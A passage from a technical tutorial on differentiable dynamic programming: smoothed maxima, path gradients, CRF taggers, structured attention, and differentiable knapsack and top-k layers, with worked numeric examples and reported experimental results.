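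The loss on the score avoids this problem, since its gradient for C approaches −1 as the temperature falls. Taking the logarithm of the path probability also helps, because differentiating the logarithm divides by the same tiny probability that made the path gradient small. The gradient of −log P(C) with respect to C's value is −(1 − P(C))/γ, which is about −20 at γ = 0.05. A later layer that uses the mask as an input generally does not offset the small gradient in this way.

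With the squared penalty, the gradient can become exactly zero. If a node has two options whose totals differ by γ or more, the better one gets a probability of 1, and small changes in the scores don't affect that probability. Mensch and Blondel warn about this in their translation experiments, where they used γ = 10 for the squared penalty and γ = 2 for entropy. As long as γ was not too low with the squared penalty, its exact value made little difference to their results.

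### Computing the path gradient without the matrix

The expected path is the first derivative of the smoothed best score, so the derivative of the expected path is that score's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For 20 words and 10 tags, the tagging graph has 1,920 edges, including those at the start and end, and the Hessian has about 3.7 million entries. Backpropagation needs only the product of the Hessian and z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the edge masses.

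Mensch and Blondel compute this product with a technique that Pearlmutter published in 1994. Multiply each edge's mass by its entry in z, add up the results and differentiate the sum while holding z fixed. This gives the Hessian times z. The sum is also the average total of z along a random path, which one forward pass can compute:

v′₁ = 0

v′ᵢ = the sum of qᵢⱼ · (zᵢⱼ + v′ⱼ) over the parents j of i

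During this pass, the program also records how fast each soft backpointer would change if the scores moved in the direction z. With the entropy penalty, this rate is

q′ᵢⱼ = qᵢⱼ · (zᵢⱼ + v′ⱼ − v′ᵢ) / γ

A backward pass then applies the product rule to the mass recursion, eᵢⱼ = eᵢ · qᵢⱼ:

e′ₙ = 0

e′ᵢⱼ = q′ᵢⱼ · eᵢ + qᵢⱼ · e′ᵢ

e′ⱼ = the sum of e′ᵢⱼ over the children i of j

The numbers e′ᵢⱼ are the entries of the product.

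If z is 1 on the "take C" edges and 0 elsewhere in the knapsack at γ = 1, then v′ is 0.366 at the last cell, so the probability of taking C changes at a rate of 0.366 × (1 − 0.366) = 0.232 and the probability of skipping it changes at −0.232. The backward pass sends 0.232 to capacity 1, where A no longer fits, and −0.232 to capacity 3. From capacity 3, the walk takes A with probability 0.953, whether or not it takes B on the way. The probability of taking A therefore changes at a rate of −0.232 × 0.953 = −0.22, which matches the covariance formula.

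Each pass handles every edge once. Backpropagating through the expected path takes roughly twice as much computation as backpropagating through the smoothed score. Standard software such as PyTorch can also compute the product by recording the backward pass and differentiating it again. Mensch and Blondel's version ran up to 50 times faster on the tagging graph. It uses a simpler chain of operations, and they wrote it for that graph's fixed layout.

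### Named entities in four languages

In 2018, Mensch and Blondel compared the two kinds of loss on named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organizations in text. They used the English and German data from the CoNLL 2003 benchmark and the Spanish and Dutch data from CoNLL 2002. A recurrent network processed each sentence word by word and produced a vector for each word. A linear classifier turned the vectors into tag scores, and a learned matrix added a score for each pair of neighboring tags.

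The loss on the score with the entropy penalty was the standard CRF loss. For the loss on the path, they compared the tag probabilities at each word with the correct tag, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for entropy and the squared distance for the squared penalty. With a single correct tag per word, the divergence reduces to the negative logarithm of that tag's probability. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds:

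| Penalty | Loss on | English | Spanish | German | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | score | 90.80 | 86.68 | 77.35 | 87.56 |
| Entropy | path | 90.47 | 86.20 | 77.56 | 87.37 |
| Squared | score | 90.86 | 85.51 | 76.01 | 86.58 |
| Squared | path | 89.49 | 84.07 | 76.91 | 85.90 |

The loss on the path did worse in six of the eight comparisons. German was the exception with both penalties. With entropy, the two losses were never more than half a point apart, while with the squared penalty the gap reached 1.44 points in Spanish. The best and worst scores across all the losses differ by more than a point in every language, and by 2.6 points in Spanish, although Mensch and Blondel describe the losses as performing within 1 percent of each other. So the path gradient does not clearly improve accuracy when the correct tags are available.

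The squared penalty makes the model's uncertainty easier to interpret because it gives most taggings zero probability. For "Union Bank of Switzerland", it left two main taggings, either one four-word organization or an organization called "Union Bank" followed by the country. Entropy leaves every tagging with some probability, so there is no short list to show a user.

### Attention over paths that nobody has labeled

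The path gradient is needed when the correct path is unknown, as in attention. When a translation model produces a word, its attention layer gives every word of the source sentence a weight and averages their vectors with those weights. Ordinary attention gets the weights from a single softmax. The training data contain translations but no correct weights, so the error in the translation has to pass back through the weights.

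Kim, Denton and colleagues (2017), in *Structured Attention Networks*, replaced the softmax with a small tagging model. Each source position gets one of two tags, "attend" or "ignore", and the model scores pairs of neighboring tags, so it can learn to select groups of adjacent positions. A position's weight is based on its probability of being tagged "attend". The tagging model added only four parameters to the translation model. To train it, Kim and colleagues differentiated the forward-backward algorithm by hand.

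Kim and colleagues tested the layer on Japanese-to-English translation, measured in BLEU, a 100-point scale for overlap with human translations. On unsegmented Japanese characters, the model scored 12.6 with ordinary attention, 13.1 when it chose each position independently and 14.6 with the tagging model. When a separate tool had divided the text into words, the scores were 14.1, 13.8 and 14.3. The researchers considered this smaller gain unlikely to be statistically significant. Japanese is written without spaces, so a model that reads characters has to work out which ones belong together, and selecting groups of neighbors helps it do so.

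Mensch and Blondel's own translation tests are consistent with this reading. Between French and English, where spaces already separate the words, the tagging model did not improve the scores and ran at half the speed. From French to English, ordinary attention and the entropy version both scored 27.96, and the squared version scored 27.19. From English to French, the scores were 28.08, 27.98 and 27.28, respectively.

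Kim and colleagues also reported that the "attend" probabilities quickly saturated, which made training difficult. The most effective remedy was to divide them by their sum, even though the result was no longer a true average over taggings. The covariance formula explains the difficulty, because the derivative of a probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p)/γ, which vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1.

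The clearest gains came from an artificial task in which the model rewrote nested arithmetic formulas. The attention layer averaged over trees in which each symbol has one parent. On formulas nested four deep, the deepest in the training data, the model produced on average 64.5 percent of the output before its first mistake, compared with 23.3 percent for ordinary attention. At depth six, the figures were 18.2 and 8.5 percent. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same layer raised accuracy only from 86.2 to 86.8 percent.

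Finding a better path does not always improve the answer. Kim and colleagues tested a chain in which each step selects one supporting fact, using questions about short stories. The chain found the right sequence of facts 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 39.6 percent for a standard model that chose facts one by one. Its answers were no more accurate (81.0 percent against 81.4 percent) because one correct fact was enough on many of the tasks.

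### Tagging layers on pretrained encoders

When these experiments were run, most taggers used recurrent networks. Today's taggers usually start from a pretrained encoder such as BERT, a large network whose vector for each word reflects the rest of the sentence. According to *DeformAr* (2025), a work on evaluating named-entity recognition, these taggers often use a linear classifier that chooses each tag independently, while CRFs remain more common with recurrent networks.

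Floquet, Le Roux and Tomeh (2026), in *Diffusion-MF*, measured what a CRF adds in each case. They trained taggers with and without one, both on encoders that learned only from the task's own data and on large pretrained encoders:

| Task | Task data only, independent tags | Task data only, CRF | Pretrained, independent tags | Pretrained, CRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English named entities (F1) | 73.75 | 78.89 | 91.74 | 92.11 |
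| Parts of speech, four languages (accuracy) | 92.60 | 94.68 | 97.78 | 97.75 |
| Chinese word boundaries and parts of speech (F1) | 77.01 | 83.78 | 95.25 | 95.26 |

The CRF adds 2 to 7 points without pretraining but almost nothing with it. In the English test, the independent tagger already used fixed rules that exclude impossible sequences, such as a name that ends without having begun. Without those rules or pretraining, it scored only 69.72, which is 9 points below the CRF. The rules account for about 4 of those points, and the CRF's learned scores for pairs of tags account for about 5. With the pretrained encoder, the rules made no useful difference either.

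Other recent comparisons had similar results. *An Empirical Study of Causal Relation Extraction Transfer* (2025) tested CRFs on two versions of BERT that mark causes and effects in text, and found a significant benefit on only one dataset, with one of the encoders. In *STINER*, Ech-Chammakhy, Azrara and colleagues (2026) found that adding a CRF lowered F1 on posts about cyberattacks by 1.9 to 5.4 points for four of five pretrained encoders. It raised F1 only for the weakest encoder, by 5.2 points, and made tagging seven to nine times slower.

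Ech-Chammakhy and colleagues attribute the losses to the irregular language of social media, which they think conflicts with the CRF's strict tag patterns. But a CRF whose pair scores are all zero makes the same predictions as the linear classifier. The losses may therefore come more from training the extra layer on only about 1,500 posts than from any limit on what a CRF can represent.

A CRF still helps when the encoder's output lacks information about neighboring positions. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter language model, without retraining it, to track objects through short stories. A small network took the model's vector at the end of each sentence and predicted where each person was and who held each object. A fixed rule then derived the objects' locations from these predictions. Predicting each sentence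 separately gave the correct location 46.2 percent of the time. A CRF with fixed pair scores raised this to 67.4 percent, and a CRF whose pair scores depended on the current sentence raised it to 98.1 percent.

The large second step makes sense for stories. Mary's location should normally carry over from one sentence to the next, but not when the new sentence describes her walking to the kitchen. Fixed pair scores cannot distinguish the two cases, but a recurrent network that read the whole story could, and it reached 99.6 percent without a CRF. With only 280 training stories, it reached 89.4 percent, against 81.5 for the CRF on separate sentences.

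Some current work aims to make such layers faster or extend them to longer inputs. *Bregman Conditional Random Fields* (Corro, Lacroix and Le Roux, 2025) reports accuracy comparable to a CRF's with a model that can process all positions in parallel. *Streaming Structured Inference with Flash-SemiCRF* (Johnson, Goralski and colleagues, 2026) keeps exact gradients for models that label whole segments of long sequences, such as genomes.

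Floquet and colleagues also use the tag probabilities inside a larger system, which starts from random tags and revises the whole sequence several times, using approximate CRF probabilities at each revision. The training loss depends on these probabilities, so its gradient must pass through them. For English named entities, the system scored 80.65 without pretraining, compared with 80.14 for a version that revised each tag independently and 78.89 for an ordinary CRF. With a pretrained encoder, the three scores were 92.51, 92.49 and 92.11, so nearly all of the small improvement over the ordinary CRF came from the repeated revisions rather than from using CRF probabilities in them.

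## Choosing items under a weight limit

Some tasks require a network to pick a few items from a larger set when space is limited, such as products for a shelf. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues turned the knapsack dynamic program into a network layer for these tasks. An earlier part of the network supplies a value for each item, and the weights and capacity are known in advance. The layer returns each item's inclusion, the probability that the item is in the packing.

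With the entropy penalty, this is the smoothed knapsack from the earlier sections. With other penalties, inclusions can be exactly 0 or 1, which brings the output closer to a usable packing, but the result may then depend on the order of the items.

### From item values to inclusions

At each cell where item i fits, the layer computes the smoothed maximum of a = vᵢ + V(i−1, c−wᵢ), the total for taking the item, and b = V(i−1, c), the total for skipping it.

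Q, the probability of taking the item, is 0 where the item doesn't fit. Elsewhere it depends only on the temperature γ and the difference d = a − b:

- entropy: Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/γ))
- Gini: Q = (d + γ) / (2γ), cut off at 0 and 1
- Tsallis: Q = ½ · (1 + s · √(2 − s²)), where s is d/(2γ), cut off at −1 and 1

The Gini penalty is γ times the squared penalty from the earlier sections. With it, the smoothed maximum is Q·a + (1 − Q)·b + γ·Q·(1 − Q), which is the average total plus a bonus for an uncertain choice. The Tsallis penalty, which raises each probability to the power 1.5, lies between Gini and entropy.

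Gini smoothing gives these scores for the three-item knapsack at γ = 1, with the items in the order A, B, C. The values of Q are in brackets.

| Items allowed | Capacity 0 | Capacity 1 | Capacity 2 | Capacity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 (1) | 3 (1) |
| A, B | 0 | 2 (1) | 3 (0) | 5 (1) |
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 3.0625 (0.25) | 5.0625 (0.25) |

The first three rows match the hard table, because one option leads by at least 1 at every cell. Only the choice about C is close. At the last cell, taking C gives 4.5 and skipping it gives 5, so Q = (−0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.25.

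The backward pass then produces the masses:

| Items allowed | Capacity 0 | Capacity 1 | Capacity 2 | Capacity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An item's inclusion is the sum of mass times Q along its row. For A this is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, for B it is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1, and for C it is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. Only {A, B} and {B, C} keep any probability, while entropy leaves some for all six packings:

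| Penalty at γ = 1 | A | B | C | Packings with nonzero probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gini | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Tsallis | 0.674 | 1 | 0.326 | 2 |
| entropy | 0.604 | 0.881 | 0.366 | 6 |

With a small change, the recursion selects exactly k items, an operation called top-k. Every item gets a weight of 1, and the capacity is k. In the first row, the score is 0 at capacity 0 and minus infinity elsewhere, which rules out any selection that leaves capacity unused. Choosing exactly two of the three items with entropy at γ = 1 gives inclusion probabilities of 0.81 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.69 for C, which sum to 2 before rounding.

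### Time and memory

For n items and capacity C, running time and memory grow with n × C. But each cell depends only on the row above, so a graphics processor can compute all the capacities in a row at once. With 30 items and a capacity of 100, the roughly 3,000 cells take 30 sequential steps. The backward pass also computes a row at a time, from the last row to the first.

Weights and capacity must be whole numbers, so the unit affects the size of the table. A capacity of 20 kilograms needs 21 columns in kilograms and 20,001 in grams. If every weight is a multiple of 500 grams, dividing the weights and capacity by 500 shrinks the table without changing the answer. Rounding the weights first shrinks it further but loses some precision. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues also suggest storing only some of the table and recomputing the rest during the backward pass.

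### When the order of the items matters

Reordering the items doesn't change which packings fit or what they are worth, so it should not change the inclusions either. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues prove that entropy is the only smoothing penalty that guarantees this among those that are convex, separable and zero when a choice is certain.

The proof uses a knapsack with room for only one of three items. The recursion compares the empty knapsack with item 1, then the result with item 2, and then with item 3. Adding a large constant to all three values makes the empty knapsack irrelevant, so the recursion in effect combines items 1 and 2 first, then item 3. If the list is reversed, it combines items 3 and 2 first. The two orders always give the same smoothed best score only if the smoothed maximum is associative, and Mensch and Blondel had already shown that this requires smoothing with entropy.

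This knapsack problem has three identical items, each worth 5. Gini smoothing at γ = 1 gives them the same unequal probabilities as the three tied paths in the earlier example, with the last item getting the highest probability.

In the knapsack with A, B and C, item order makes no difference with Gini until γ exceeds 2.5. At γ = 4, A and C have inclusions of 0.499 and 0.430 if A comes before C, and 0.545 and 0.370 if C comes first. The effect depends on the strength of the smoothing relative to the differences in value. If the items always arrive in the same order, a network can learn to compensate by adjusting the values. If the order varies from one example to the next, as it might with search results, the same item can get a different inclusion each time.

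### Which penalties can return an exact packing

The second theorem concerns the slope of the penalty as a probability approaches 0 or 1. Suppose one option trails another by d. Moving a little probability to the worse option lowers the average total by d per unit moved, but it also reduces the penalty, which is lower when the choice is less certain. With entropy, the reduction per unit grows without limit as the worse option's probability approaches zero, so that option always receives some. With Gini, the reduction is never more than γ per unit, so an option that trails by γ or more receives nothing. With Tsallis, the cutoff is 2γ.

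Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues prove that, with a separable, strictly convex penalty, the layer can return exact packings only if the penalty's slope is bounded in this way. If the slope is unbounded, the output is never exact, however low the temperature, unless only one packing fits. If the slope is bounded, every packing that fits is the exact output for some set of item values, and whenever one packing is strictly best, the layer returns it exactly at every temperature up to some positive limit.

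The proof also provides a temperature that is certain to be low enough:

γ = Δ / (τ + 2(n − 1)M)

Here Δ is the winning option's smallest lead at any decision along the best path. For the penalty at γ = 1, τ is the lead at which a choice becomes certain, and M is the penalty's largest size. In the example, the leads are 0.5 for skipping C, 2 for taking B and 3 for taking A, so Δ is 0.5. For Gini, τ is 1 and M is 1/4, and the formula gives 0.25. The guarantee is conservative here, since the layer returns {A, B} exactly at any temperature up to 0.5.

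As γ shrinks, the mask from entropy regularization quickly approaches the hard mask but never equals it. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues show that the total difference between the two masks is at most n times the number of packings times exp(−δ/γ), where δ is the gap between the best and second-best scores. In the example, this bound is 0.12 at γ = 0.1, and the actual difference is 0.013.

As in tagging, however, the path gradient is usually zero once the output is exact.

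### Learning from known selections

If the training data include the correct packing, the network can instead learn from the smoothed best score, as a tagger does. This kind of loss is called a Fenchel–Young loss. It is the smoothed best score minus the correct packing's score, plus a term that depends only on the correct packing and makes the lowest possible loss zero. The gradient is still the soft mask minus the correct mask.

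Suppose again that the expert packed {B, C}. For Gini at γ = 1, the extra term is zero, so the loss is 5.0625 − 4.5 = 0.5625 and its gradient is (0.75, 0, −0.75). If training raises C's value to 4, {B, C} is worth 6, which is 1 more than {A, B}. The Gini mask then equals the expert's mask, so the loss is zero and training on this example stops. With entropy, the loss keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the gap between the values.

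This loss still works when the layer's output is exact. At γ = 0.25, the Gini layer returns exactly {A, B}, and the gradient is (1, 0, −1), so gradient descent lowers A and raises C.

### Training on averages and using real packings

When a later part of the network uses the selection, training on soft masks creates a train-test gap. The later part learns from averages such as (0.75, 1, 0.25), but in use it receives masks of zeros and ones. Suppose it adds a penalty for packing A and C together, calculated by multiplying their two entries. No packing within the weight limit contains both, so the penalty should always be zero, but the soft mask gives 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19.

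Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues address this by sampling. The program runs the random walk described earlier, which takes n steps once the table is ready and always returns a packing within the weight limit. The probability of a packing is the product of the probabilities of the decisions that produce it. For {A, B} under Gini, this is (1 − 0.25) × 1 × 1 = 0.75.

The forward pass is then hard, meaning that the later layers receive the sampled packing rather than the soft mask. Sampling has no useful derivative, so the backward pass computes a surrogate gradient by multiplying the gradient of the loss, evaluated at the sampled packing, by the Jacobian of the soft mask.

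The surrogate gradient is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient when the loss is linear in the mask, as with the total price of the selected items. For other losses, it is generally biased. The true gradient is the gradient of the average loss over all the packings that the layer might sample, and it depends on the difference in loss between each pair of packings, L(y) − L(y′). Averaged over many samples, the surrogate gradient equals the gradient computed by replacing each difference with a linear estimate from the slopes at y′, ∇L(y′) · (y − y′). This estimate is exact when the loss is linear.

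The squared error against the expert's packing {B, C} shows the size of the bias. Under Gini at γ = 1, the layer samples {A, B} three quarters of the time, with an error of 2, and otherwise samples {B, C}, with an error of 0. Raising C's value moves probability to {B, C} at a rate of 0.5, so the true slope of the average error is −1. The surrogate slope is −2 for {A, B} and 0 for {B, C}, so its average is −1.5, which has the right sign but is 50 percent too steep. If the loss is instead the fee for packing A and C together, the true slope is zero because the layer never packs both, but the average surrogate slope for C's value is 0.25. Training would then lower C's value even though this doesn't reduce the average fee.

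Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues tested the method on a small task, using gradient descent to recover hidden item values from the soft mask those values produce. Sampling did almost as well as using the soft mask directly. Two methods that passed the single best packing forward didn't recover the values.

This is weak evidence for the surrogate gradient in general, because the task used squared error. The gradient of squared error is linear in the mask, so its average over sampled packings equals the gradient at the average mask. Sampling and the soft mask therefore have the same average gradient in this test and differ only in noise. In addition, the target was a soft mask, which a single hard packing cannot match.

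### Gradients from an unmodified solver

Smoothing the recursion requires a dynamic program and access to its inner steps. Other methods run an existing solver unchanged and estimate a gradient from its solutions. *Optimizing Rank-based Metrics with Blackbox Differentiation* argues for this approach because it lets a network use fast, specialized solvers, and it applies to problems with no practical dynamic program.

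One option is to add random noise to the item values, solve the problem many times and average the solutions. *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020) shows that this average changes smoothly with the values and derives a formula for its slopes. If the noise for each item j is ε times a standard normal variable Zⱼ, the slope of the average solution with respect to item j's value is the average of the product of the solution and Zⱼ/ε. If item C is packed more often when its noise is positive, raising its value must increase how often it is packed on average. The method doesn't require differentiating the solver, and the noisy problems can be solved in parallel.

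With ε = 1, the noisy knapsack has an average mask of about (0.64, 0.98, 0.36), which is close to the Tsallis and entropy masks but difficult to estimate. With ten draws, the estimate of C's inclusion has a standard deviation of 0.15. The slope of that inclusion with respect to C's value is about 0.27, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.19.

The noise also defines a different distribution from the Gibbs distribution. Berthet and colleagues describe it as easy to sample from but lacking a simple formula for a solution's probability. The Gibbs distribution generally has a simple formula but is hard to sample from. For the knapsack, the dynamic program makes it easy both to sample from the Gibbs distribution and to compute a solution's probability, so noise is less useful. Noise is still used for other problems, and *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost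 Regularization* (2026) investigates it for training predictors by the quality of the resulting decisions.

*Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Pogančić, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) replaces the stepped loss with a continuous function that interpolates between the steps. Computing this function's gradient takes only one extra solution. The program subtracts λ times the loss gradient with respect to the mask from the item values, then solves again. The gradient with respect to the item values is the old mask minus the new one, divided by λ. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) describes this as a one-step finite difference.

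In the example, the squared error has slopes (2, 0, −2) with respect to the mask. With λ = 0.5, the values 3, 2 and 2.5 become 2, 2 and 3.5, the solver returns {B, C} and the gradient is (2, 0, −2). With λ = 0.1, the values become 2.8, 2 and 2.7. The solver still returns {A, B}, and the gradient is zero because the shift is too small to change the solution.

Straight-through estimation, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville described in 2013, does not require solving the problem again. The forward pass uses the hard packing. The backward pass treats the layer as if its output equaled its input, so it uses the gradient with respect to the mask as the gradient with respect to the values.

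The table below compares the methods on the squared error against {B, C}:

| Method | Passed forward | Gradient for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Soft mask, Gini, γ = 1 | (0.75, 1, 0.25) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) |
| Sampled packing, same γ | {A, B} or {B, C} | (2, 0, −2) or zero |
| Average over noise, ε = 1 | (0.64, 0.98, 0.36) | (0.68, 0.00, −0.68) |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | {A, B} | (2, 0, −2) |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.1 | {A, B} | zero |
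| Straight-through | {A, B} | (2, 0, −2) |

Straight-through estimation works here because the error has a nonzero slope for both A and C. Suppose the later layers respond only to C, with slopes (0, 0, −2). The straight-through gradient would then raise C and leave A unchanged. The soft Gini gradient is (1, 0, −1), which also lowers A, because A has to come out of the knapsack to make room for C.

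### Predicting item values from past selections

Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues first compared these approaches on PyEPO, a software library for training networks whose predictions are used as inputs to an optimization problem. The task was to predict item values from features, using known best packings as the training target. They generated 18,000 knapsack problems for each of four sizes (10, 25, 50 and 100 items). Each item weighed between 3 and 8 units, and the capacity was half the total weight. At 100 items, the dynamic-programming table has about 27,500 cells.

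The experiments measured relative regret, the share of the best possible value lost by packing according to the predicted values. For example, choosing a packing worth 4.5 when the best is worth 5 gives a relative regret of 10 percent. Across ten random seeds, the Fenchel–Young losses from the smoothed dynamic program were fast to compute and consistently gave lower regret than four other methods: noise with ten draws, interpolation, a form of straight-through estimation, and a loss that contrasts the correct packing with others. All the methods used the same fast knapsack solver, so none was slowed down by a poor one.

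The comparison with the noise-based method is the most informative because that method also uses a Fenchel–Young loss. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2023) describes estimating the gradient of this loss by solving the problem repeatedly. The main difference is therefore between an exact average from one smoothed table and an estimate from ten noisy solutions. Interpolation and straight-through estimation were instead trained on squared error between masks, so the loss may explain some of their disadvantage. None of the four competing methods was a network fitted directly to the true item values, although the dataset contains them.

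### Stocking a simulated store

In a second test, a network chose which of 20 items a store should display to each of 80 customers in turn. Each item weighed 1 to 5 units, the display could hold 40 units, and the store started with five of each item. Each customer bought one displayed item or nothing, according to preferences hidden from the network. Purchases reduced the stock and changed how attractive items were to later customers. The goal was to maximize total revenue.

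The training method, structured reinforcement learning, has no correct selection to use as a target, so it samples 32 possible displays and uses a second network to estimate how good each one is. Their weighted average becomes the target for a Fenchel–Young loss. The original version, by Hoppe and colleagues in 2025, adds noise to the item values both to generate the displays and to estimate the gradient. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues replaced both steps with one smoothed table that supplies all 32 samples and the exact soft mask, so the program doesn't have to solve a new knapsack for every draw.

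In 10,000 test episodes, their version earned more revenue than three alternatives: the original, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and a rule that displayed the most expensive items that fit. Its gradients were less noisy and took less time to compute. Gini and Tsallis reduced the noise the most because they give many displays zero probability, so the samples vary less. Revenue came close to that of an "expert" program that knew customers' preferences and checked every possible display at each step. The expert is a strong comparison but not an upper limit, since it maximizes expected revenue from the current customer and ignores the effect on later ones.

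The weight limit was fairly loose. With everything in stock, 989,034 of the 1,048,576 possible displays fit, or 94 percent. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about reducing the computation and noise of gradients than about handling a tight constraint.

### Finding three digits in one image

The PyEPO and store experiments used Fenchel–Young losses, so they needed the soft mask but not its derivative. The third experiment needed the path gradient. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues averaged images of three different handwritten digits into one blurred image and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The encoder scored each of the ten digit classes and described a writing style for each. A top-k layer selected three classes, and a decoder drew one image per class. The reconstruction was the average of these images, weighted by the selection.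 The digits had no labels, so training the encoder required backpropagating the reconstruction error through the top-k layer.

The table shows the test error, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 30 training runs:

| Top-k method | Soft selection | Sampled selection |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.2315 | 0.2319 |
| Tsallis | 0.2321 | 0.2315 |
| Entropy | 0.2684 | 0.3830 |
| LapSum | 0.2316 | – |
| Sander and colleagues | 0.2323 | – |
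| Xie and colleagues | 0.2824 | – |

The last three rows are top-k methods by other researchers. LapSum (Struski and colleagues, 2025) also covers ranking and sorting. *Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k* (Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that can also return exact zeros. *Differentiable Top-k with Optimal Transport* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2020) treats selection as moving mass between two distributions.

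Gini and Tsallis clearly beat entropy, but they practically tie with LapSum and the method of Sander and colleagues. For plain top-k selection, the dynamic program is therefore not measurably more accurate than the best of the other methods. Its advantage is that the same construction also handles weights and sampling.

Sampling made almost no difference with Gini and Tsallis because their selections soon settled on exactly three classes. Once all the probability is on one selection, the sample equals the average, so the train-test gap disappears. Entropy cannot put all the probability on one selection, and sampling raised its error by 43 percent.

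A further test supports the idea that exact selections explain the lower error. The training loss included a small term that pulled the selection toward treating all classes equally. Removing the term left the error at 0.231, with an average of 3.0 classes in use. Making it ten times stronger spread the selection over 9.6 classes and raised the error to 0.284.

Straight-through estimation failed on this task. Both with the hard top-k selection and with added noise, its error was about 2.1, nine times that of Gini. Another loss term, meant to keep the writing-style descriptions close to a standard distribution, grew to more than 10¹³, compared with about 155 for Gini and Tsallis.

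## A network that predicts the knapsack decision table

In the smoothed knapsack, a formula turns the scores at each cell into a probability of taking the item. A neural network can instead learn to output that probability by imitating the program that fills the table. This approach belongs to neural algorithmic reasoning, the training of neural networks to carry out known algorithms step by step. If a network has learned the steps themselves, it should be able to repeat them on larger problems than it trained on.

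Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues (2025), in *KNARsack*, trained one network to fill the knapsack table and another to backtrack through it. They also wrote a soft version of backtracking with no learned parts, which splits probability mass as the smoothed knapsack does. This version worked well on tables from a trained network, but their attempts to train a network through it failed.

An ordinary dynamic program already solves these problems without errors, so the knapsack serves only to test whether a network can learn such an algorithm. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) describes the longer-term aim of transferring learned algorithms to noisy real-world data.

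### Filling the table row by row

The table network has one node for each capacity from 0 to C. At each step, the network receives the weight and value of the next item, and the nodes exchange messages. Each node then outputs the best score at its capacity and Q(i, c), the probability of taking item i at capacity c. The probabilities from each step form one row of the decision table. Training supplies the correct scores and decisions for every row, intermediate answers known as hints.

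To fill a cell, the network must compare the score directly above it with the score wᵢ columns to the left. Požgaj and colleagues helped it find the right column by labeling each pair of nodes with the difference between their capacities. All differences of 9 or more share a label. The items weigh between 1 and 8, so the labels distinguish every jump the recursion needs. The researchers describe this labeling as crucial to successful training.

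Larger problems also have larger best scores. Each item is worth at most 1, so a packing from the training data can't be worth more than 16, but a packing chosen from 64 items can be. A standard network predicted scores that were too low on the larger problems. Požgaj and colleagues therefore built a homogeneous network, in which multiplying every item value by ten multiplies every predicted score by ten and leaves the decisions unchanged. The exact recursion has the same property, since max(10a, 10b) is 10 · max(a, b). A smoothed recursion has it only if the temperature γ is also multiplied by ten.

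Making the network homogeneous meant removing its bias terms, normalization layers and gates. Multiplying the test values by ten lowered the standard network's F1 score for "take" decisions at the training size from 0.991 to 0.460, while the homogeneous network's score stayed at 0.989. With 64 items, a capacity of 16 and the original values, the homogeneous network scored 0.972 and the standard one 0.909.

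### Two ways to backtrack

The backtracking network receives the item weights and the predicted decision table. It uses two steps for each item, one to take or skip it and one to move to the new remaining capacity. Merging these into one step made the network less accurate on larger problems.

The network that reconstructs the packing from the decision table does not receive the item values. When Požgaj and colleagues included them, accuracy on larger problems fell even with a perfect decision table. They concluded that the network was using the values to guess the packing instead of following the table. They suspect that the same shortcut explains why a single network that both predicted the table and reconstructed the packing was too unstable to train.

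Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, found a comparable shortcut in a network that was supposed to imitate insertion sort. After four steps, they could already read the sorted list from the network's internal state for 32 of 64 test lists of 16 numbers, although the real algorithm never finished before step 14. Correct final answers therefore don't show that a network has learned the intended steps.

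The soft procedure follows the table by construction. It is the backward pass of the smoothed knapsack, except that the network's Q(i, c) divides the mass at each cell. With E(i, c) again for that mass, the inclusion of item i is

s(i) = the sum of E(i, c) · Q(i, c) over all capacities c

The masses still describe a random walk, and the inclusions are still the average of its packings. But the network predicts the probabilities, whereas the method of Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues derives them from a smoothed maximum. The masses are therefore no longer the gradient of a smoothed best score, and the convex training loss based on that score is not available. The smoothed recursion also guarantees that an item is included only where it fits, which the network has to learn.

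Suppose a network fills the table for the three-item knapsack and gives the correct decision a probability of 0.9 wherever an item fits. C should stay out, so its inclusion probability is 0.1. B should go in at both cells the walk can reach, so its inclusion probability is 0.9. A fits only if the walk has skipped C, so its inclusion probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The walk returns the best packing, {A, B}, with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73.

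### Results on larger problems

Požgaj and colleagues trained their network on problems with up to 16 items and a capacity of up to 16. They tested it on up to 64 items and a capacity of 64, with 64 problems at each size and three training runs. To get a definite packing, they added items in order of predicted probability until they reached the capacity.

The table gives the share of problems in which this packing exactly matched the best one, with the F1 score for individual items in brackets. "Direct" is a network that predicts the packing from the weights, values and capacity without imitating the decision table.

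| Items | Capacity | Direct | Standard table network, learned backtracking | Homogeneous table network, learned backtracking | Homogeneous table network, soft backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
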